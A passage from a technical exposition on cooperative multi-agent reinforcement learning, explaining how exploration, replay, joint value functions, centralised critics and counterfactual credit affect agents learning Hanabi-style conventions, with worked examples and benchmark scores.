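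*Likelihood Quantile Networks for Coordinating Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the same effect, in which an agent can receive a low reward for the best action because a teammate failed to do its part. As a result, plain Q-learning estimates the results of exploration.

The usual remedy is to reduce ε over time, which makes the partner more reliable. In this example, hinting becomes the better option once ε falls below 0.24. But by then the hinter has learned to prefer the safe option, so it hints only when a random move happens to be that hint, and lowering ε makes this rarer. At ε = 0.1, it happens in one game out of 60. With a learning rate of 0.1, the hint's value needs about four more tries to climb from 0.75 past 0.8, which takes roughly 240 games. If ε drops straight to 0.01, the value rises faster with each try, but the hinter tries the hint only once in 600 games,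 so recovery takes about 1,800 games.

### Stale experience

The partner's learned response changes too, so a replay buffer contains games in which the partner responded differently than it does now. In the three-card game, a hint is worth 1/3 with a partner that ignores hints and 1 with a partner that always follows them. If the partner ignored half of the stored hints and followed the other half, their average value is 0.67. A safe option worth 0.8 would then look better than a hint, even though the current partner always follows hints and a hint is now worth 1.

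In *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues argue that an independent learner without a replay buffer can gradually keep up with its teammates, but that a buffer keeps giving it outdated experience. Earlier researchers had used short buffers or turned replay off, but both choices waste data, and deep Q-learning relies on replay for stability. Foerster and colleagues proposed two ways to keep using replay.

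One is to weight each stored transition by how likely the teammates' actions are now, compared with when the program stored it:

weight = π_now(teammates' actions) / π_then(teammates' actions)

Suppose the partner used to play one of its three cards at random, and now always plays the card the hint points at. An old success gets a weight of 1/(1/3) = 3, and an old failure gets 0. One old hint in three was a success, so the weighted average is 1, the hint's current value. To compute these weights, the program must record the probabilities of the teammates' actions during training. The weights are the same importance-sampling ratios used to correct multi-step returns, but here they correct for changes in the teammates, who are part of the agent's environment. They can be just as noisy. Under partial observability they are also only approximate, because they don't account for how a change in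 the teammates' policies affects which histories lead to an observation.

The other method adds a "fingerprint" to the agent's input, a few numbers that indicate when the experience was collected. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the training iteration, exploration rate and policy version as examples. The network can then learn that a hint was worth 1/3 early in training and is worth 1 now, instead of averaging the two. If the fingerprint includes ε, the network can also learn that the hint is worth 0.75 at ε = 0.3 and 0.92 at ε = 0.1. Foerster and colleagues found that their methods made replay usable for independent learners in StarCraft combat tasks.

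Agents with separate networks can also fail to coordinate if they replay different games during training. Omidshafiei and colleagues give the example of two agents that each choose between two actions and score only if they choose the same one. If one agent trains on games won with the first action and the other on games won with the second, they learn different actions and score nothing when they play together, even though each agent's choice is sensible given the games it trained on. Omidshafiei and colleagues have all the agents train on the same episodes and time steps, which requires only that the agents agree on a random seed beforehand.

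Turn-taking removes that conflict if the second agent sees the first one's choice, because it can match that choice. The problem remains for conventions about hidden cards, where the first player's action is informative only if the second player interprets it as intended. Hu and Foerster's independent learners sampled each player's record of a game separately and still learned to play Hanabi well. Their players shared one network, so the same weights encoded both sides of a convention, which probably limited the conflict.

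### Reacting less to bad outcomes

If low rewards often come from a partner's random moves, an agent can give them less weight. Distributed Q-learning does this in the most extreme way. It raises a value whenever a new target is higher and never lowers it:

Q(h, a) ← max { Q(h, a), r + γ max Q(h′, a′) }

One success gives the hint a value of 1, and no later failure can lower it. When the team sees the whole state and the environment is deterministic, the method learns the same values as a central Q-learner.

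Hysteretic Q-learning still lowers values, but more slowly. It uses the learning rate α when the target is above the current value and a smaller rate β when it is below. For an action that scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the upward and downward corrections balance at

Q = p / ( p + (1 − p) β/α )

With β/α = 0.4, the value of the hint to the exploring partner settles at 0.88 instead of 0.75, so the hinter now prefers it to the safe option.

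The same formula shows where the method misleads. Suppose that the agent can also gamble on a card from the deck, which succeeds 70 per cent of the time whatever the partner does. The three learning rules give these values:

| Action | Value once nobody explores | Ordinary Q-learning | Hysteretic, β/α = 0.4 | Distributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe option | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Hint to a partner with ε = 0.3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 1 |
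| Gamble on the deck | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.85 | 1 |

The hysteretic learner ranks the hint first, but it also ranks the gamble above the safe option. At this ratio, it would prefer any gamble with more than about a 62 per cent chance of success to a certain 0.8. Both the hint and the gamble give the agent a series of ones and zeros, and it cannot tell from that series whether a 0 came from the partner or from the deck. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that hysteretic learners tend to drift towards worse policies when random rewards are misleading in this way. The inflated values also spread to earlier actions, which bootstrap from them.

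Omidshafiei and colleagues combined hysteretic learning with recurrent Q-networks and same-episode replay, and tested this on a pursuit game. Agents move at the same time on a grid whose edges wrap around. They score 1 only if they capture their targets simultaneously. With two agents and one target on an 8 × 8 grid, the hysteretic learners averaged 0.76 and ordinary recurrent Q-learners 0.05. A harder version had two targets, which the agents failed to see 30 per cent of the time. There, the ordinary learners became unstable on a 5 × 5 grid and learned nothing on 6 × 6 and 7 × 7 grids, while the hysteretic learners did well on all three sizes. Sharing parameters did not improve the ordinary learners.

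The hysteretic agents were optimistic, and at the start of a game they overestimated the return they would get. They still learned to coordinate with β anywhere from 0.1 to 0.6 of the normal rate, and did best between 0.4 and 0.5. The game suits the method because bad outcomes come mostly from a teammate failing to arrive in time. In a card game, the shuffled deck adds randomness that the agents should learn from.

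Lenient Q-learning starts out optimistic and becomes less so with experience. It keeps a temperature T(h, a) for each history and action, and ignores a downward correction with probability

1 − exp( −K · T(h, a) )

where K is a constant. The temperature falls a little with every update. If K·T starts at 2 and shrinks by a tenth each time, the agent ignores 86 per cent of downward corrections at first, 50 per cent after 10 updates and 8 per cent after 30. The gamble's value then falls back to 0.7, as it should. The hint's value falls to 0.75 if the partner still explores at ε = 0.3, or to 0.92 if ε has dropped to 0.1 by then. Leniency therefore has to last until the partner's exploration has faded, and in the meantime the agent will also overrate gambles.

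In *Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), lenient agents were more likely than hysteretic ones to find the best policy in a fully observable object-carrying task with random rewards. Under partial observability, most histories in a long game occur only once, so their temperature would hardly fall and the agents would stay optimistic about them. The 2017 method groups similar states so that they share a temperature, and Amato suggests that grouping histories would extend it to partial observability.

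Amato also describes likelihood Q-learning, in which an agent estimates the whole distribution of returns and makes smaller updates towards outcomes that are unlikely under this distribution. Adding it to hysteretic recurrent learners improved their performance. Like the other methods in this group, it infers from the rewards alone whether a teammate was exploring. A program that trains the whole team together doesn't have to infer this, because it can record which moves were random.

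### Exploration blurs what an action reveals

When a partner sees cards that a player can't, the partner's choice of action is evidence about those cards. The player can use this evidence only if it knows how the partner chooses, and the evidence is weaker when the partner makes random moves.

Let x be one possible arrangement of the hidden cards and B(x) the probability the player gives it. After the partner takes action u, Bayes' rule gives the new probability

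B′(x) = π(u | x) B(x) / Σ π(u | x′) B(x′)

where the sum runs over all the arrangements x′ and π(u | x) is the probability that the partner would choose u if the arrangement were x. For a partner that never explores, π(u | x) is 1 if u is its best action given x and 0 otherwise, so its action rules out every arrangement in which it would have done something else. For a partner that explores with probability ε over |U| actions,

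π(u | x) = (1 − ε) · [u is the best action given x] + ε/|U|

The bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The second term is the same for every arrangement, so no action rules out any arrangement.

Suppose there are two possible arrangements, each with probability 0.5, and the partner would give a certain hint only in the first one. With five actions and ε = 0.5, it gives the hint with probability 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 in the first arrangement and 0.1 in the second. The hint raises the probability of the first arrangement to 0.6/0.7, or 0.86. Without exploration it would be 1. The blur is worse when the partner's message is surprising:

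| Partner's ε | Probability after the hint, starting from 0.5 | Starting from 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Exploration affects credit as well as how players interpret hints. A Hanabi player who thinks a card is playable with probability 0.40 will usually not risk a life on it. The hint then adds 0 to the hinter's round sum, although it would have worked between two players who never explore.

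A low ε reduces the damage. In Hu and Foerster's Hanabi runs, no player explored with a probability above 0.1, and a player in the two-player game has up to 20 actions. With these values, a hint raises the probability of the fact it signals from 0.5 to more than 0.99, but from 0.01 to only 0.65. Exploration therefore interferes most with conventions that convey unlikely facts. Bard and colleagues had turned exploration off after a short initial phase, which makes actions easy to interpret but stops the team from trying new conventions.

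### The Simplified Action Decoder

Hu and Foerster's method, the Simplified Action Decoder, or SAD, lets agents explore without hiding what they would have done. At each move in training, the acting agent chooses two actions. The first is the usual ε-greedy action, which the game carries out. The second is the greedy action, the one the agent currently values most. The game ignores it, but the teammates receive it as an extra input at the next step. The update then uses the greedy action u*:

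B′(x) = [u* is the best action given x] · B(x) / Σ [u* is the best action given x′] · B(x′)

The formula no longer contains ε, so in the example the probability rises to 1 even if the partner explores half of the time. A recurrent network learns to extract the information from its inputs, so the agents do not compute these probabilities themselves. The formula shows how much information is available.

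The agents can share their greedy actions only during centralised training. After training they stop exploring, so the action a teammate sees is the greedy one, and the program copies it into the extra input. The method needs little beyond an ordinary recurrent Q-learner, centralised training and a way for agents to observe one another's actions. Hu and Foerster suggest that where teammates can see only an action's effects, they could use a learned model to infer the action.

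They first tested the idea on a small game. Two players each receive a private card, 1 or 2. The first player chooses one of three actions, and the second sees that choice before making its own. If both always choose the second action, they score 8 whatever the cards. They can score 10 with every pair of cards, but only if the first player uses its action to signal its card. This resembles the choice between the safe option and the hint above. Independent Q-learning with a table of values averaged about 9.5. The same learner with the greedy action as an extra input averaged 9.97, with a standard error of 0.02 over 100 runs. In full Hanabi, the size of the gain depended on the number of players.

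SAD deals with only one of the two effects of exploration. The game still carries out the random move, so if a partner that should have played a card discards one instead, the team doesn't get the point and the hinter's reward is lower. In the earlier example, the hint would still be worth 0.75. Hu and Foerster trained a joint value function for the whole team to deal with this problem.

The extra input also creates situations in training that never occur afterwards. If a player's greedy action is a hint but the game carries out a discard, the teammate learns which hint the player intended without receiving the hint itself. With ε at most 0.1, this happens on fewer than one move in ten.

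### The Bayesian Action Decoder

SAD simplifies an earlier method, the Bayesian Action Decoder (BAD). *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Song and colleagues, 2019) describes the conflict as one between exploring, which requires a policy with a lot of randomness, and communicating, which requires a policy with little.

BAD resolves the conflict by randomizing the rule that produces the action instead of the action itself. All players track the same public belief, the probability of each hidden card given only what everyone has seen. A policy uses this belief to choose a rule that gives the acting player an action for every private observation it might have. In the small game above, a rule for the first player could be "with card 1, choose action 1; with card 2, choose action 3", and there are 3² = 9 such rules. The acting player then takes the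 action that the rule prescribes for its own card.

The policy explores by picking rules at random. Every player uses the same random seed, so they all know which rule is in use, however unusual it is. When the first player chooses action 3, the second player knows for certain that the first player holds card 2. Each action follows exactly from a known rule, so the belief update contains no ε.

The method is harder to scale because the number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of private observations, so Foerster and colleagues had the policy choose the action for each private observation separately. Hanabi also has too many possible hands to track exactly, so they kept separate probabilities for each card and estimated the updates by sampling. The resulting beliefs had 40 per cent less uncertainty about the players' hands than beliefs based only on the literal content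 of hints. That difference measures how much information the agents' conventions carried.

Hu and Foerster list the drawbacks of BAD that led them to a simpler method. BAD needs an explicit belief and the computation to update it, expert knowledge of the game's rules, and facts that all the players share. The published version also trained a population of agents, which used more games. On the small matrix game, the independent Q-learner that averaged about 9.5 matched BAD's result.

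### Whether common benchmarks require memory

Researchers often take good scores on cooperative benchmarks as evidence that their agents remember the past and infer what their teammates know. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, using 37 scenarios from MPE (small worlds of moving particles), SMAX, Overcooked, two-player Hanabi and MaBrax (where several agents control parts of one simulated robot).

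They trained recurrent and feed-forward agents with both independent PPO and MAPPO, a version of PPO that uses a centralised critic. They ran 10 random seeds, tuned the settings for each scenario, and did not share parameters between agents. They counted a scenario as benefiting from memory if the recurrent agents scored significantly higher than the feed-forward ones and the recurrent agents' memory contained information about their next action that their current observation did not.

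All 37 scenarios met the second condition, but only 16 (43 per cent) met both. So the agents' actions nearly always depended on the past, but in more than half of the scenarios this brought no reliable gain. Memory could also hurt performance, as the median difference between the two kinds of network was in favour of the feed-forward one in 14 scenarios.

Tessera and colleagues used three further measures of how agents' behaviour was connected. One was whether what an agent had seen and done helped predict a teammate's action, beyond what the teammate's own history predicted. The others were whether agents' actions were linked at the same time step, and whether one agent's past helped predict another's later actions. The table gives the number of scenarios in which each property appeared:

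| Benchmark | Scenarios | Memory raises the score | Teammate's information predicts actions | Actions linked at the same step | Past actions predict a teammate's later ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SMAX, original maps | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| SMAX, revised maps | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| MaBrax | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Hanabi | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Overcooked, version 1 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
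| Overcooked, version 2 | 11 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 11 |

Only MPE showed all four properties in every scenario. Overcooked provides a check on the measures because players see everything in version 1, while the designers of version 2 deliberately hid some information from each player. As expected, the share of layouts in which a teammate's information mattered rose from 20 to 82 per cent. But memory didn't raise the score in any layout of either version, so hiding information from players does not by itself make memory useful.

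The last three columns probably overstate how common these properties are. Tessera and colleagues counted a property as present if its measure was higher on the real data than its average on data in which they had shuffled each agent's actions. If the actions were unrelated, the real value would still be above that average about half of the time by chance. They also took the highest value over all agents and training methods, which makes a positive result even more likely. The finding about memory is safer because it also requires a significant difference in scores.

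In Hanabi, recurrent agents scored only 0.279 points more than feed-forward ones, which was not a significant difference. This is surprising because players depend on hints from earlier turns. One likely reason is that the standard Hanabi software gives each player a summary of what past hints have revealed about the cards, so even a network without memory has the hints' literal content. It would need memory only for a hint's implied meaning, which depends on when the partner gave it and what else the partner could have done.

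The networks may also have been too weak to use that information. Tessera and colleagues attribute the small gap to the two algorithms' failure to use recurrence well in Hanabi. Their default recurrent layer had 128 units, while Hu and Foerster's agents had two layers of 512. Tessera and colleagues stress that all their measures describe the agents they trained, and that a stronger algorithm could give different results on the same game. The lack of links between actions at the same step, however, follows from the rules of Hanabi, which give only one player at a time a real choice.

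## Joint value functions and centralised critics

Even with the action decoder, a partner's random moves still lower the value a player learns for a hint. Hu and Foerster dealt with this by learning a joint value function, which gives one value to the whole team's actions. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO can also share information in training by giving it to the value function used to evaluate each player's moves.

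### Building a team value from individual values

A separate value for every combination of histories and actions would be far too large to learn. Players could not use it in a game either, since none of them sees the others' histories. Value decomposition avoids both problems. Each agent i keeps a value Q_i that depends only on its own history and action, and the team value combines these individual values. In value-decomposition networks, or VDN, the combination is a sum:

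Q_team = Q_0(h(t, 0), u_0) + Q_1(h(t, 1), u_1) + … + Q_(P−1)(h(t, P−1), u_(P−1))

Here h(t, i) is agent i's history at move t and u_i is its action. QMIX replaces the sum with a learned function that can be nonlinear but never decreases when an individual value increases. The function takes the full game state as input, so the weight of each individual value can change with the state.

In both methods, the joint action with the highest team value consists of each agent's own highest-valued action. The program can therefore find this joint action one agent at a time, and after training each agent can act alone. Only the team value has a training target, which comes from the shared reward.

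### One update with one real choice

In a turn-based game, only one term of the sum involves a decision at each move. Suppose agent 0 of three gives agent 1 a hint at move 0, and nobody scores on that move. The current values are:

| Agent | At move 0 | Value | At move 1 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Hints | 0.5 | Passes | 0.4 |
| 1 | Passes | 0.3 | Best action: plays the hinted card | 0.8 |
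| 2 | Passes | 0.2 | Passes | 0.3 |
| Team | | 1.0 | | 1.5 |

The target for move 0 is

R(1) + γ [ Q_0(h(1, 0), pass) + max Q_1(h(1, 1), a) + Q_2(h(1, 2), pass) ]

With γ = 0.9, this is 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35, so the team value of 1.0 is 0.35 too low. With a learning rate of 0.1 and values in a table, each of the three values for move 0 rises by 0.035. Agent 2's value rises too, although agent 2 only passed. This is harmless because passing was its only legal action, so a higher value for passing changes no decision. However, the individual values therefore do not measure each agent's contribution. Adding 1 to all of agent 0's values and subtracting 1 from all of agent 2's would leave every team value unchanged.

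Now suppose that agent 1 explores at move 1 and discards a card, an action with an individual value of 0.1. The target for the hint stays at 1.35, because it contains the maximum over agent 1's choices. The bad result lowers only the estimate for discarding. An independent learner in agent 0's place would use the target

R(1) + γ Q_0(h(1, 0), pass)

Its Q_0 estimates the team's whole return, so agent 1's random discards lower its value of passing.

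This difference changes the choice in the earlier example, where an independent learner values a hint to an exploring partner at 0.75 and so prefers a safe option worth 0.8. With a joint value function, the estimates settle at 1 for the partner's correct response and 0 for the others. The target for the hint uses the value of 1, so the hinter prefers the hint. The hint's joint value is still 1 when two partners must both respond correctly in turn.

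Longer returns reduce this advantage because they include the actual reward from any random reply inside the window. If the target sums two rewards before bootstrapping, the hint is worth 0.75 again. Hu and Foerster used n-step returns for all their agents, so their joint value corrected for exploration only at the end of each window.

The joint learner also stores each game as one record containing every player's view, instead of one record per player. To keep the amount of data per update about the same, Hu and Foerster reduced the batch from 128 records to 64 games for two players, 43 for three, 32 for four and 26 for five. As a side effect, all the players learn from the same games at the same time, which Omidshafiei and colleagues recommended for independent learners.

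### What the waiting players add

In Hanabi, the waiting players can see the acting player's hand, but the acting player cannot. Suppose the team can expect 8 more points if that hand is good and 4 if it is poor, and both are equally likely. If the acting player learns independently, its targets vary between 8 and 4 depending on a hand it cannot see. If the joint value is instead a sum of the players' values, a waiting player's value can be 2 higher for the good hand and 2 lower for the poor one, so the acting player's value only has to account for the effect of its own action.

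A sum cannot represent every team value, because it requires the gain from changing one agent's action to be the same whatever the other agents do or see. The usual counterexample is again the matching game, in which two agents move at once and score 1 only if they choose the same action. If the data contain all four combinations of actions equally often, the best-fitting sum gives each combination 0.5. If the agents instead take turns and the second sees the first one's choice, a sum can represent the game's values, because the second agent's own value can be 1 for the matching action and 0 for the other.

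What remains is the case in which the right action depends on something that only a waiting player can see. In the three-card game, the hinter knows whether its hint pointed at the matching card. The partner does not. The true team values at the partner's move are:

| | Partner plays the hinted card | Partner plays another card |
|---|---|---|
| The hint was right | 1 | 0 |
| The hint was wrong | 0 | 0.5 |

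Playing the hinted card is better by 1 in the top row and worse by 0.5 in the bottom row, but a sum must give the same difference in both. If half the hints in the data are right and the partner follows 90 per cent of them, the best-fitting sum puts the top left cell at 0.925 instead of 1, a small error. But if both players still act at random, so that a third of the hints are right and the partner follows a third of them, the best fit is 1/3 in every cell. The hinter then has no reason to prefer a right hint, and the partner has no reason to follow it. Independent learners start from the same position, so decomposition does not help the players find their first convention.

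QMIX can do somewhat better here. Its mixing function can give the partner's value full weight in the top row and none in the bottom row, which fits the top row exactly and replaces the bottom row with its average. It cannot reverse the partner's ranking of actions between the rows, but this matters little in this game because the partner cannot tell the rows apart and so could not act on the reversal. The full-Hanabi comparisons below use VDN and include no score for QMIX.

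### Critics that receive hidden cards

PPO uses its value function, or critic, only during training, to judge whether an action turned out better than expected. The critic can therefore receive information that the players lack. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* compares independent PPO, in which the policy and the critic both receive the player's own observation, with multi-agent PPO, in which the critic receives additional information, which in Hanabi is the player's own cards. Both versions sum the reward over each round, so any difference in their scores comes from the critic's input and not from missing rewards.

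Subtracting a better-informed estimate does not change what the policy learns on average. Write π(a) for the probability of action a given the player's history, and b for the critic's estimate. The term that the critic adds to the policy's update is, on average,

Σ π(a) · ∇ log π(a) · b = b · ∇ Σ π(a) = b · ∇ 1 = 0

This holds for every hidden hand separately, because the policy's probabilities do not depend on the hand and b does not depend on the action.

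Including the hand in the critic's input makes the advantage estimates less noisy. In the example of the hand worth 8 or 4 points, suppose that all other luck in the game adds a variance of 1. A critic without the hand predicts 6 every time, so the estimated advantages have a variance of 4 + 1 = 5. A critic with the hand predicts 8 or 4, and the variance falls to 1. To detect a difference of 0.5 points between two actions at three standard errors, the learner needs about 360 trials of each action without the hand and 72 with it.

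Letting the critic see the hand reduces noise most when the advantage estimate covers a long stretch of play. In a one-step estimate, a critic that doesn't see the hand leaves it out of the values both before and after the move, so the hand adds little noise.

Giving a critic more input does not always improve it. In StarCraft combat tasks, the same researchers tried four kinds of critic input. Joining all the agents' observations worked badly, especially in large teams, where the input becomes very long. The game's own general description of the battle worked better but fell short on the harder maps, probably because it leaves out details about the individual agent, such as which actions it can take. Combining that description with the agent's own observation worked well, and removing duplicated features helped further on a few maps. The critic for Hanabi similarly adds the missing cards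 to the player's own view.

### When the critic receives only the state

A critic that receives the true state but no history can mislead the policy, because the value of a state depends on what the players remember. In the three-player version of the three-card game, player 0 hints, player 1 passes and player 2 plays the card that player 0 pointed at. Suppose the state includes the cards, the target and whose turn it is, but not the hint. If player 0 points at each of the three cards equally often, player 2 scores in a third of the games, and the critic learns a value of 1/3 for the state after the hint, whichever card player 0 chose.

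With γ = 1, the one-step advantage of each hint is then

R(1) + V(state after the hint) − V(state before the hint) = 0 + 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

and player 0 never learns to point at the right card, although player 2 would have used the hint perfectly. If the critic's input also includes the history, the value after a right hint is 1 and after a wrong one 0. The advantages become 2/3 and −1/3.

The error comes from using the critic's estimate in place of future rewards. If the learner uses the actual result and subtracts the state value only as a baseline, the right hint also gets 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. Summing rewards over a round also prevents the error for a teammate's first reply, so in Hanabi this kind of critic would mainly distort credit for effects that appear more than a round later. Multi-agent PPO largely avoids the problem because its critic still receives the player's own observation, which records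 what past hints revealed. In the recurrent version, the critic also has a memory.

### Full-game scores up to 2021

The table gives mean scores out of 25. Hu and Foerster averaged the scores of the final agents from 13 training runs, testing each agent on 100,000 games. The PPO results are averages over at least three runs, each trained for at most 10 billion steps and tested on 10,000 games.

| Method | Shared in training | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
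|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | Network weights only | 23.77 | 23.02 | 21.99 | 20.60 |
| VDN | Sum of values | 23.83 | 23.71 | 23.03 | 21.18 |
| Action decoder | Sum of values, greedy actions | 23.87 | 23.69 | 23.27 | 22.06 |
| Independent PPO | Network weights only | 24.00 | 23.25 | 22.52 | 20.75 |
| Multi-agent PPO | Own cards, to the critic | 23.89 | 23.77 | 23.57 | 23.04 |

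With two players, the independent learners keep up with the others, and independent PPO scores highest. They fall behind as more teammates move between a player's turns. Multi-agent PPO trails independent PPO by 0.11 points with two players, but leads by 0.52 with three, 1.05 with four and 2.29 with five. VDN's lead over independent Q-learning also grows at first, from 0.06 to 0.69 to 1.04, but shrinks to 0.58 with five players, where both methods reach a perfect score in only about 2 per cent of games.

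Averages hide how much the runs differ. The best runs, which earlier work usually reported, scored as follows:

| Best run | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow, 2019 | 20.64 | 18.71 | 18.00 | 15.26 |
| Recurrent actor-critic, 2019 | 22.73 | 20.24 | 21.57 | 16.80 |
| Bayesian Action Decoder | 23.92 | – | – | – |
| Independent Q-learning | 23.97 | 23.69 | 22.76 | 21.29 |
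| VDN | 23.96 | 23.99 | 23.79 | 21.80 |
| Action decoder | 24.01 | 23.93 | 23.81 | 23.01 |
| Independent PPO | 24.19 | 23.87 | 23.06 | 22.54 |
| Multi-agent PPO | 24.23 | 24.01 | 23.71 | 23.16 |

With five players, the best run of independent PPO scores 1.8 points above its average, compared with 0.1 for multi-agent PPO. One benefit of the centralised critic is therefore more consistent results across runs.

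The first two rows show the agents that Bard and colleagues published with the benchmark. With five players, Hu and Foerster's independent Q-learner beats Rainbow by six points, which is much more than any gain from replacing independent learning with joint learning. The Q-learner had a recurrent network and trained on billions of moves, while Rainbow trained on 100 million.

Hu and Foerster also tried an extra training task, in which each player had to predict which of its own cards were playable or safe to discard. This raised the best two-player score to 24.08, but lowered the average with three, four and five players.

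### Why larger teams score less

More moves between turns are only one possible cause of the decline. A larger team also takes more cards from the deck at the start, even though players hold four cards instead of five in games of four or five players, so fewer cards are left to draw. Counting one final turn each, two players can play or discard at most 42 cards, three or four players 38, and five players 35. A perfect score requires playing 25 of these, which leaves at most 17, 13 and 10 discards respectively. Bard and colleagues calculate a limit of 29 hints for two players, and the same method gives 25 for three or four players and 22 for five. Larger teams also need conventions to cover more choices, such as which teammate should act on a hint that everyone has seen.

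These difficulties affect every method, so they can explain why all the scores fall but not why some fall faster. From two players to five, multi-agent PPO's score falls by 0.85 points and independent PPO's by 3.25. The two methods differ only in the critic's input, which suggests that noise causes the gap. In a five-player game, four teammates move between one player's turns. They can see that player's cards when they choose their moves, so a critic without those cards cannot anticipate what they will do. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly.

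Training time may also account for some of the gap. Hu and Foerster's agents for three to five players were still improving when training stopped after 72 hours, so the results would understate how well a slower method might eventually do. Larger teams are not a fundamental obstacle, since hand-written "hat-coding" strategies, in which one hint carries a coded message to all the other players at once, come close to perfect scores with three to five players, though they do poorly with two.

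### Results since 2025

Recent results weaken the link between independent learning and poor scores in large teams. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, trained independent PPO with a recurrent network and an unusually large entropy bonus, a reward for keeping the policy random. After training, each agent took its most probable action. The main aim was to make agents from separate training runs play well together, and in Hanabi they played almost as well with each other as with their own training partners. The method also held the record scores for three, four and five players, which have since been beaten, according to Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*.

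Sokota and colleagues set that record with Ataraxos, which they developed mainly for the board game Stratego. For Hanabi, they trained a policy and a value estimate by self-play, with strong regularisation and large updates early on and smaller updates later. Training each policy took two days on a single graphics processor. They describe the policy and the value estimate as two outputs of one network and mention no separate critic that receives the hidden cards. If that description is complete, the strongest Hanabi policy to date was trained without a centralised critic.

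Ataraxos can also search before each move. A second network, trained on the true hidden cards, proposes hands that the player might be holding. The program plays out 10,000 simulated games, divided evenly among the legal actions, and shifts the policy towards the actions that scored best. The averages over 10,000 test games are:

| | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
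| Network alone | 24.454 | 24.612 | 24.466 | 23.485 |
| All players search | 24.654 | 24.863 | 24.852 | 24.410 |
| Perfect games with search | 77.5% | 89.9% | 88.4% | 58.1% |

Three-player teams now score higher than two-player teams, with or without search, so longer waits between turns do not necessarily lower scores. Five-player teams still score lowest, but they gain the most from search, and more than half of that gain comes from just one player using it.

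*A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) introduces R3D2, which reads the game as text and scores each action by comparing an encoding of the situation with an encoding of the action's description. This lets one network play with two to five players. R3D2 learns by self-play much like an independent Q-learner, with one-step targets. It scores 20 or more with two to four players and about 18 with five, which is lower than specialised agents from 2019. But its scores hardly drop when it plays with copies from other training runs, while ordinary independent Q-learners lose many points.

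Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, tested 17 language models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on Hanabi without training them on the game. Each team consisted of separate copies of one model, and each model played ten games at each team size. The best averaged 15 to 18 points, under a rule that lets a team keep its points after losing its last life. Most of the strongest models scored lower in larger teams, though the decline was milder than the one Ramesh and colleagues cite for specialised agents. These teams had never learned from a shared reward, so credit assignment cannot explain their decline.

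## Crediting an action through the responses of later agents

A joint value function estimates how well the whole team will do, but its individual terms do not measure what each agent contributed. An older line of research measures the contribution directly by comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had acted differently (a counterfactual comparison). When agents take turns, the result depends on whether the comparison lets later agents react to the change.

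### Difference rewards and the aristocrat utility

In *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, Wolpert and Tumer (2011) give an example with two routers that each have one packet to send. Each router can use a shared link, which has a total cost of x³ when x packets use it, or a private link, which has a cost of 2. If only one router uses the shared link, its cost is 1. If both use it, the total cost is 8, compared with 4 if both use their private links.

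A difference reward compares the team's reward R with the reward it would have received if agent k had taken some default action c_k and the others had done the same as before:

D_k = R(a_k, others' actions) − R(c_k, others' actions)

The default action here is to use the private link. If both routers use the shared link, the total cost is 8. It would have been 3 if one of them had used its private link, so each gets a difference reward of −5. If only one uses the shared link, the total cost is 3 instead of the 4 it would be if both used their private links, so that router gets +1. The second term of the difference reward D_k is the team's reward when agent k's action is replaced by the default. It doesn't depend on what agent k did, so any change of action that raises D_k also raises the team's reward.

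Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) name two drawbacks in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*. Finding the reward for the default action requires a simulator or a learned model, and a sensible default is hard to choose in many problems.

The aristocrat utility needs no default. It subtracts the average reward over the actions the agent's own policy π_k might have chosen:

U_k = R(a_k, others' actions) − Σ π_k(a′) R(a′, others' actions)

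According to *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, the name loosely reflects the comparison between an agent's actual action and its average action. Suppose one router is on the shared link and the other chooses it half of the time. The average cost is 5.5, so the second router earns −2.5 for joining the shared link and +2.5 for staying off it. Both kinds of credit reduce the effect of the other agents' choices on the signal. This matters most in large groups, where agents learn poorly from the full team reward, as *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* notes for team games in general.

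### Letting the partner reply

In one version of the three-card game, the first player either passes or hints by pointing at the matching card, and the partner then plays a card. The first player hints half of the time. The partner scores with probability 0.9 after a hint and 1/3 after a pass.

Suppose the first player hints and the partner plays its left card, which matches. Both formulas above compare the team's score with what it would have been if the first player had passed and the partner had still played its left card. That score is also 1, so the hint's credit is 1 − 1 = 0. If the partner plays a wrong card, the credit is 0 − 0 = 0. A hint can only change which card the partner plays, and the comparison holds that card fixed. This comparison was right for the routers because they chose at the same time and neither could react to the other.

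Wolpert and Tumer note that routers which minimise the total cost of the current traffic can still do badly over time, because their choices also affect later traffic. They propose "effect sets" to account for these delayed side effects.

For agents that take turns, the repair is to fix only what happened before the action and to let the later agents respond to each alternative:

A_k = E[ R | earlier actions, a_k ] − E[ R | earlier actions ]

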